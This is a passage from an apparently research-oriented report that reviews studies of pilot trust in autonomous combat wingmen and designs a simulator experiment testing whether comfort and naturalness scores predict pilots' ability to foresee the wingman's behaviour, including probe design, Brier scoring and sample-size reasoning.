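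Training can also work quickly, as it did for the French aircrew who practised checking a drone's targets. To teach pilots to predict a wingman, the training would have to include rare situations, and the simulator would have to run the same software version as the aircraft.

### What the trials measured

Pilots have judged an autonomous system's decisions in live-flight dogfights. *Measuring Perceived Agent Appropriateness in a Live-Flight Human-Autonomy Teaming Scenario* (Lyons, Highland and colleagues, 2022) describes a study in which six students at the US Air Force Test Pilot School took part in fights where software directed a human pilot against an adversary. The researchers developed an *agent appropriateness scale* to record how appropriate the software's behaviour seemed in each fight. The ratings varied across the adversary's three levels of difficulty.

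Appropriateness is closer to understanding than comfort is, because the pilot has to judge whether an action suited the situation. But a pilot can rate an action as appropriate after failing to predict it. A wingman that cuts a corner on patrol for a good reason might get the highest rating from a pilot who had expected it to follow the boundary. Six people are also too few to show whether the scale would work for fighter pilots in general.

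*Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026) describes another live-flight experiment, which tested a system that helps pilots divide their attention. The pilots did other combat tasks while simulated autonomy appeared to fly their own aircraft. With the system on, they performed those tasks better, trusted the autonomy more and had a lower workload. The higher trust may have been justified, but the reported measures don't show whether the pilots could better predict what the aircraft would do.

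| Study | Comfort, liking or appropriateness | Trust | Performance | Prediction of the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyons and colleagues | Appropriateness | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Agbeyibor and colleagues | Comfort and liking | Yes | Yes | No |
| Wang and colleagues | No | Yes, in retrospect | Compared with a human pilot | No |
| Bowers and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | Three questions |
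| Scielzo and Lin | Free comments | Yes | Yes | No |
| Smith and Schnell | Not reported | Yes | Yes | Not reported |

Only one of these studies checked people's predictions of what the machine would do, and its participants were students and university staff playing a simple game. No published flight or simulator study from 2026 seems to have asked fighter pilots to predict an autonomous wingman's next move and checked their answers.

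There is direct evidence that fighter pilots can adjust their trust to each wingman's reliability, that people can do well with an AI partner whose actions they predict poorly, and that experienced military pilots can lose awareness when automation acts by itself. The claim that fighter pilots will mispredict wingmen in rare situations, as airline pilots did with their automation, still rests on analogy, as does the hope that simple commands and joint training will prevent this. The analogy is strongest for a wingman that is out of sight, runs recently updated software and has just lost its link, and weakest for one that flies close by and follows a few fixed rules that the pilot has practised with it.

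## How could one test whether the scores predict understanding?

Researchers would have to collect the scores and test pilots' predictions with the same wingmen. A simulator is best for this because they can stage a lost datalink without endangering anyone and change one feature of the wingman while keeping the others fixed. The pilot study that Dantas and colleagues proposed could be the starting point, but it would also need rare events, questions that ask pilots to predict what the wingman will do, and wingmen designed so that a pilot can feel comfortable with one without understanding it, or the reverse.

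### Four versions of the same wingman

Researchers could compare four versions of the system, pairing smooth or abrupt wingman motion with a display that either shows the pilot the wingman's mode changes or hides them.

All four versions fly the same routes and start each turn at the same moment, but the abrupt versions roll faster and make sharper corrections. The display that shows mode changes has one line giving the wingman's current mode, the reason for the last change and what the wingman will do if it loses its link. The other display shows only the wingman's position and the task the pilot ordered.

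Smoothness should mainly affect comfort, and the display should mainly affect understanding. If so, pilots will feel comfortable with the smooth wingman that hides its mode changes but will often mispredict it. They will feel less at ease with the abrupt wingman that shows its mode changes, but will predict it much better. Smooth motion sped up people's reactions in the handover experiments, so it might also improve predictions, which would count in favour of naturalness scores.

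Each pilot flies with all four versions, so the researchers can compare each pilot's results across versions. But a pilot who learns what one version does after losing its link may expect the next one to do the same. The versions therefore need different rules, and the pilots need to know this. One might hold formation, another turn for home, a third circle and a fourth climb to regain the signal. The researchers rotate the rules and the order of the flights among the pilots, so no version always comes first or always has the easiest rules.

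### What each pilot does

With each version, a pilot goes through the same steps:

1. The researchers record the pilot's flying hours, training and experience with uncrewed aircraft, and give a standard briefing on the wingman.
2. The pilot flies a routine 20-minute patrol, with no questions and no rare events.
3. The pilot rates the wingman's naturalness and comfort, and a computer calculates the computed scores from the recorded flight paths. The researchers then lock these numbers.
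4. The pilot flies a second patrol. The simulation stops several times without warning, and the pilot answers prediction probes, giving a probability with each answer.
5. Late in the second patrol, the wingman departs from its ordered task for a reason that routine flight never produces, such as a lost link. The researchers time how long the pilot takes to notice.

Pilots have to give their ratings before they answer the questions that probe their understanding, because those questions can make them notice what they don't know and lower their comfort. Ratings collected afterwards could match the pilots' understanding better than ratings from a real programme in which pilots never answer such questions.

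The ratings also have to come before the rare event, because a programme would use scores from ordinary flights to predict how a pilot will cope with such an event. The computed scores should use corrected formulas, since a poor result might otherwise reflect only the sign error in the collision-risk score.

### Staging rare events

Sarter and Woods built their test flight around situations that had already confused pilots, and a wingman study could draw such situations from test pilots' reports. The most useful events are those in which a pilot with a plausible but wrong mental model would make a different prediction from a pilot with the right one. If many pilots assume that a wingman will hold formation after losing its link, at least one version of the wingman in the study should do something else.

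Foyle and Hooey (2003), in *Improving Evaluation and System Design Through the Use of Off-Nominal Testing*, proposed testing systems under unexpected conditions so that success in the laboratory would be more likely to carry over into service. Results from normal operation can be a poor guide to what happens after a failure. Endsley, in *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, summarises research in which people performed better in normal conditions when automation carried out tasks for them. When the automation failed, people who had been able to queue tasks for it in advance took longest to recover.

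*Predicting Pilot Performance in Off-Nominal Conditions* (2009) combined 35 studies of how well pilots detected rare events in realistic flight simulations. Whether the pilots expected an event and where it appeared both had large effects on how often they missed it. In the wingman study, events should therefore appear in the same place with every version. Each pilot's first event is especially valuable because the pilot will be on the lookout afterwards, so each version should come first for a quarter of the pilots. Some patrols should contain no event.

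The researchers also need a rule for pilots who never notice a deviation. Suppose three of ten pilots notice it after 5 seconds and the other seven miss it. If the researchers average only the recorded times, the version gets a very good score of 5 seconds. They should instead report what share of all the pilots had noticed by 5, 10 and 30 seconds.

A pilot who responds slowly may have failed to notice an event rather than misunderstood the wingman. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, attribute many aircraft accidents partly to people missing inconspicuous, unexpected events outside the centre of their vision. Reaction times therefore complement prediction probes but can't replace them.

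### Writing prediction probes

Each probe is a statement about the wingman's future behaviour, such as "if the link failed now, the wingman would still be in formation one minute later". The pilot estimates the probability that the statement is true.

In a simulator, researchers can check such statements even if the link never fails on that patrol. They save a copy of the simulation at the moment it stops, make the link fail in the copy and see what the wingman does. If the software behaves slightly differently each time, they can run the copy a hundred times and count how often the statement comes true.

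The statements should be about behaviour that would change the pilot's next decision. About half should be true, so that a pilot who agrees with everything doesn't appear to know a lot. The researchers should also ask some "why" questions, because a pilot can make the right prediction for the wrong reason. Two people who don't know which version the pilot flew can mark those answers.

Published guidance supports planning the questions this carefully, but no standard test exists. Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy (2026), in *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, reviewed 88 studies of people's mental models of AI systems and drew up nine guidelines for more deliberate methods. They found that researchers chose methods based more on the kind of system and the habits of their field than on theory. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, list methods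 that include interviews, drawings, thinking aloud and prediction tests. The methods rest on different assumptions about what a mental model is, so their results are hard to compare.

For a wingman, the choice is fairly easy, because a prediction test comes closest to the knowledge that matters.

Scoring predictions as right or wrong can hide differences between groups. In *Loss in Value*, Hamid, Dodge and colleagues asked 69 people to predict the moves of an AI agent in an expanded version of noughts and crosses. Each participant saw one of two sets of explanations of the agent's play. Right-or-wrong scoring revealed a difference between the two groups on only one of 17 predictions. The researchers then scored each wrong prediction by how much worse the agent rated that move than the one it chose, and visible differences appeared on six.

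One of the explanations listed the agent's five best moves on its previous turn. More than a third of the people who saw the list commented that it was useful. But when the game changed direction, people who had seen the list chose its outdated moves significantly more often than people who hadn't. A wingman's display could mislead pilots in the same way if it showed a plan the wingman was no longer following, and the pilots might still like the display.

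The agent's ratings would be a poor way to grade predictions about a wingman, because a left turn and a right turn might get the same rating even though one crosses in front of the pilot. Experienced pilots should instead decide beforehand how serious each wrong prediction would be.

### Scoring confidence with the Brier score

A wrong prediction is more dangerous if the pilot is sure of it. The *Brier score* takes confidence into account. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

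$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here *N* is the number of probes, *p* is the probability the pilot assigned to a statement, and *o* is 1 if the statement was true and 0 if it was false. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1.

Suppose a pilot is 90 per cent confident in every answer but is right only half the time. The squared gap between confidence and outcome is 0.01 for each right answer and 0.81 for each wrong one, so the pilot's average score is 0.41. Lower scores are better, and someone who says 50 per cent every time scores 0.25 without knowing anything about the wingman.

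McGuinness (2004), in *Quantitative Analysis of Situational Awareness (QUASA)*, describes a related method that combines true-or-false probes with ratings of confidence. It can use a simple *bias score*, the average confidence minus the share of right answers. A positive score means overconfidence. Four imaginary pilots show why the study needs more than one of these measures:

| Pilot | Confidence in each answer | Answers right | Bias score | Brier score |
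|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the wingman well | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.09 |
| Knows it well but doubts it | 60% | 90% | −0.30 | 0.18 |
| Knows nothing and admits it | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |
| Knows nothing and is sure | 90% | 50% | +0.40 | 0.41 |

The Brier score is different for each of the four pilots, but the bias score is the same for the pilot who knows the wingman well and the one who admits to knowing nothing. The share of right answers is the same for the two pilots who know nothing, although only one of them would rely on a wrong prediction.

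It also rewards honesty. If a statement has a true probability *q* and the pilot says *p*, the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The pilot can change only the first term, which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. The second term depends on the wingman. If the wingman holds formation 70 per cent of the time and turns for home 30 per cent of the time, even a pilot who knows these probabilities exactly will score 0.21 on average. The researchers should compare pilots with the best possible score for each version, so that they don't blame a pilot for the wingman's randomness.

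A reward would encourage pilots to take the probabilities seriously. *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier study that asked people to forecast an AI agent's accuracy over rounds of 12 trivia questions and rewarded close estimates. The reward should depend on each pilot's own Brier score, because a single prize for the best score would tempt pilots to gamble on extreme answers.

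### Stopping the simulation to ask questions

Mica Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) pauses a simulation at unpredictable moments and blanks the displays. People then answer questions about what is happening, what it means and what will happen next.

Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023), in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*, compared ways to measure operators' awareness in military tests. They warned against relying on questionnaires when awareness is critical, and against assuming that operators who perform well are aware of the situation. Questions with checkable answers measure awareness more directly, but researchers have to tailor them to the operator's job and mission. These questions also interrupt the task, so Green and colleagues suggested asking them in short simulator tests alongside the full military exercise.

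Critics object that the questions change what people pay attention to. A pilot asked about the link may start watching the link indicator and so notice a failure sooner than a pilot who wasn't asked. *Shared Understanding in Human-AI Teams* (2026) raises a similar problem, that asking people to explain their mental model may influence what they say.

In *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (2021), Endsley answered the critics with data from 243 studies. SAGAT did not disrupt people's performance or depend too heavily on memory, and it detected expected differences in awareness 94 per cent of the time. The main alternative, SPAM, keeps the simulation running and the displays on, and lets people delay a question until they are less busy. It detected expected differences 64 per cent of the time and disrupted the task in 40 per cent of the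 studies that Endsley examined for this problem.

That is a good reply to the claim that freezing a simulation ruins the task, but a weaker one to the objection about attention, because a pilot could start watching the link indicator without performing any better or worse overall. The wingman study can test this by having some pilots fly the second patrol without probes. If they notice the staged deviations about as quickly as the others, the probes have probably not changed much. The researchers should also avoid asking a pilot about the rule that the staged event will trigger.

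Another objection is that blanking the displays turns the probes into a memory test. In flight, a pilot who can check the wingman's mode on a display doesn't have to remember it. The researchers could ask the pilot to answer each probe twice, first with the displays blank and then with them back on. The first answer would show what the pilot had in mind, and the second what the pilot could work out from the displays. If only the second was right, the displays contained the information but the pilot had not absorbed it.

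Other methods can't simply replace the probes. *Measuring Situation Awareness in Complex Systems* compared freeze probes with ratings and interviews after the task. Only the freeze-probe results correlated with performance on a planning task, and the three sets of results did not correlate significantly with one another. Averaging them into a single awareness score would therefore combine measures of different things.

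### Analysing the results

Some pilots give higher ratings than others regardless of the wingman. To remove this difference, the researchers subtract each pilot's average rating from that pilot's four ratings and do the same with the prediction results. They can then check whether pilots predict better with the versions they find more comfortable.

Four versions are far too few to test the separate question of whether wingman designs with higher average comfort also have higher average prediction accuracy. With only four, a correlation would have to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant. The experiment also varies smoothness and display independently, whereas in real programmes the two may improve together. Finding out how often they do would require testing a range of real wingmen.

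Comfort might also reflect experience. In the survey by Hutchins and colleagues, experience was associated with both greater comfort and fewer surprises. An air force already knows how many hours its pilots have flown, so a comfort score is useful only if it adds information beyond that. The researchers can first predict each pilot's accuracy from experience and training, then add the scores and see whether the predictions improve. They should check this on pilots whose results they did not use to build the formula.

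The most practical measure is how often pilots with high scores make wrong predictions. The researchers count the probes that comfortable pilots got wrong and, separately, those they got wrong while at least 80 per cent sure. They do the same for less comfortable pilots. A commander can use these counts to estimate how many comfortable pilots will be wrong about a lost link, but can't get that number from a correlation of, say, 0.4.

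The following invented figures compare two smooth versions of the wingman. As a simplification, pilots are 80 per cent confident in every answer about a rare event.

| Invented result | Smooth, shows mode changes | Smooth, hides mode changes |
|---|---|---|
| Average comfort rating, out of 5 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Routine predictions right | 80% | 80% |
| Rare-event predictions right | 80% | 45% |
| Brier score for rare events | 0.16 | 0.37 |
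| Pilots who noticed the deviation within 10 seconds | 75% | 30% |

Neither comfort scores nor routine predictions can distinguish these versions. If nine in ten probes concerned routine flight, overall accuracy would be 80 per cent for one version and 76.5 per cent for the other. That small gap would hide a difference of 35 percentage points in accuracy on rare events, so the researchers have to report the two kinds of probe separately.

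Suppose pilots give the abrupt version that shows its mode changes a comfort rating of 3.1, and get 80 per cent of their rare-event predictions about it right. A programme that chose by comfort would pick the smooth version that hides its mode changes, even though pilots mispredict it far more often.

### Deciding in advance what would count

The researchers should publish their criteria before the first flight. Otherwise, they could search five computed scores, several ratings and two kinds of probe until they found a combination that seemed to predict understanding.

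Pilots who fly the same version and have similar experience and training could be split into two halves by score. One reasonable criterion is that the half with higher scores should predict correctly at least 10 percentage points more often than the other half. "Clearly" in the table means the whole margin of error is either above or below 10 points.

| Verdict on a score | Routine predictions | Rare-event predictions |
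|---|---|---|
| Vindicated | Gap clearly above 10 points | Gap clearly above 10 points, and high scorers are confidently wrong at most 10% of the time |
| Limited to routine flight | Gap clearly above 10 points | Gap clearly below 10 points |
| Refuted | Gap clearly below 10 points | Gap clearly below 10 points |
| Undecided | Any other result | Any other result |

The thresholds are a matter of judgement, and an air force might want stricter ones for close formation. Each score needs to be judged separately, since comfort ratings might pass while average squared jerk fails. A result that is not statistically significant doesn't rule out that a score predicts understanding, because the study may have been too small to detect a real link.

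These criteria test whether a score can identify pilots who understand a wingman. A programme might also use scores to choose between designs. If two versions differ by less than 0.3 points in comfort but by more than 20 percentage points in rare-event accuracy, the comfort score has failed as a way to choose between them, even if it works for comparing pilots.

### How many pilots the study needs

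Fighter pilots are scarce, and the simulator studies of pilots directing four wingmen had only 13 and 14 military pilots. A study with 24 pilots could answer one of the two questions.

Comparing two versions is easier because every pilot flies both. Suppose each pilot answers eight rare-event probes per version, and the true gap between the versions varies from pilot to pilot with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. With 24 pilots, the margin of error would be about 11 points either way, so the invented gap of 35 points would be easy to detect.

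Comparing pilots with one another is harder. If their accuracy has a standard deviation of 15 points, a comparison of 12 high scorers with 12 low scorers has a margin of error of about 13 points. Researchers would have to observe a gap of more than 23 points to conclude that a score predicts understanding. With 100 pilots, the margin would shrink to about 6 points. A small study could therefore show that comfort is a bad way to choose between two designs, but a much larger one would be needed to show that comfort identifies the pilots who are ready.

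Asking each pilot more questions helps only up to a point, because a pilot with one wrong belief will give several wrong answers for the same reason. It would be better for several squadrons or allied air forces to run the same scenarios and pool their results. Instructors and retired pilots could try out the questions first, which would save the active pilots for the main study.

### Good wingmen and quiet flights

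A programme that tests only its best wingmen to save time could wrongly conclude that comfort has little to do with understanding. If nearly every pilot is comfortable, as in the Continental Airlines study, comfort scores vary little, which weakens their correlation with any other measure. For example, a correlation of 0.6 falls to about 0.35 if the spread of comfort scores halves.

Adding one terrible wingman to the test can cause the opposite error. If it moves jerkily and follows baffling rules, pilots will dislike it and fail to predict what it does. The overall correlation will then look strong but will be little help in choosing between two decent designs. The abrupt versions should therefore be no rougher than a wingman that an air force might accept.

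Quiet flights can also mislead. If the probes are so easy that almost everyone gets them right, pilots will seem to understand the wingman, and comfort will seem unrelated to understanding because there are hardly any errors to explain. The researchers should adjust the difficulty in trial runs until pilots get roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the routine probes right. They should not remove hard rare-event probes just because most pilots get them wrong, since those may be the situations in which a comfortable pilot most needs a warning.
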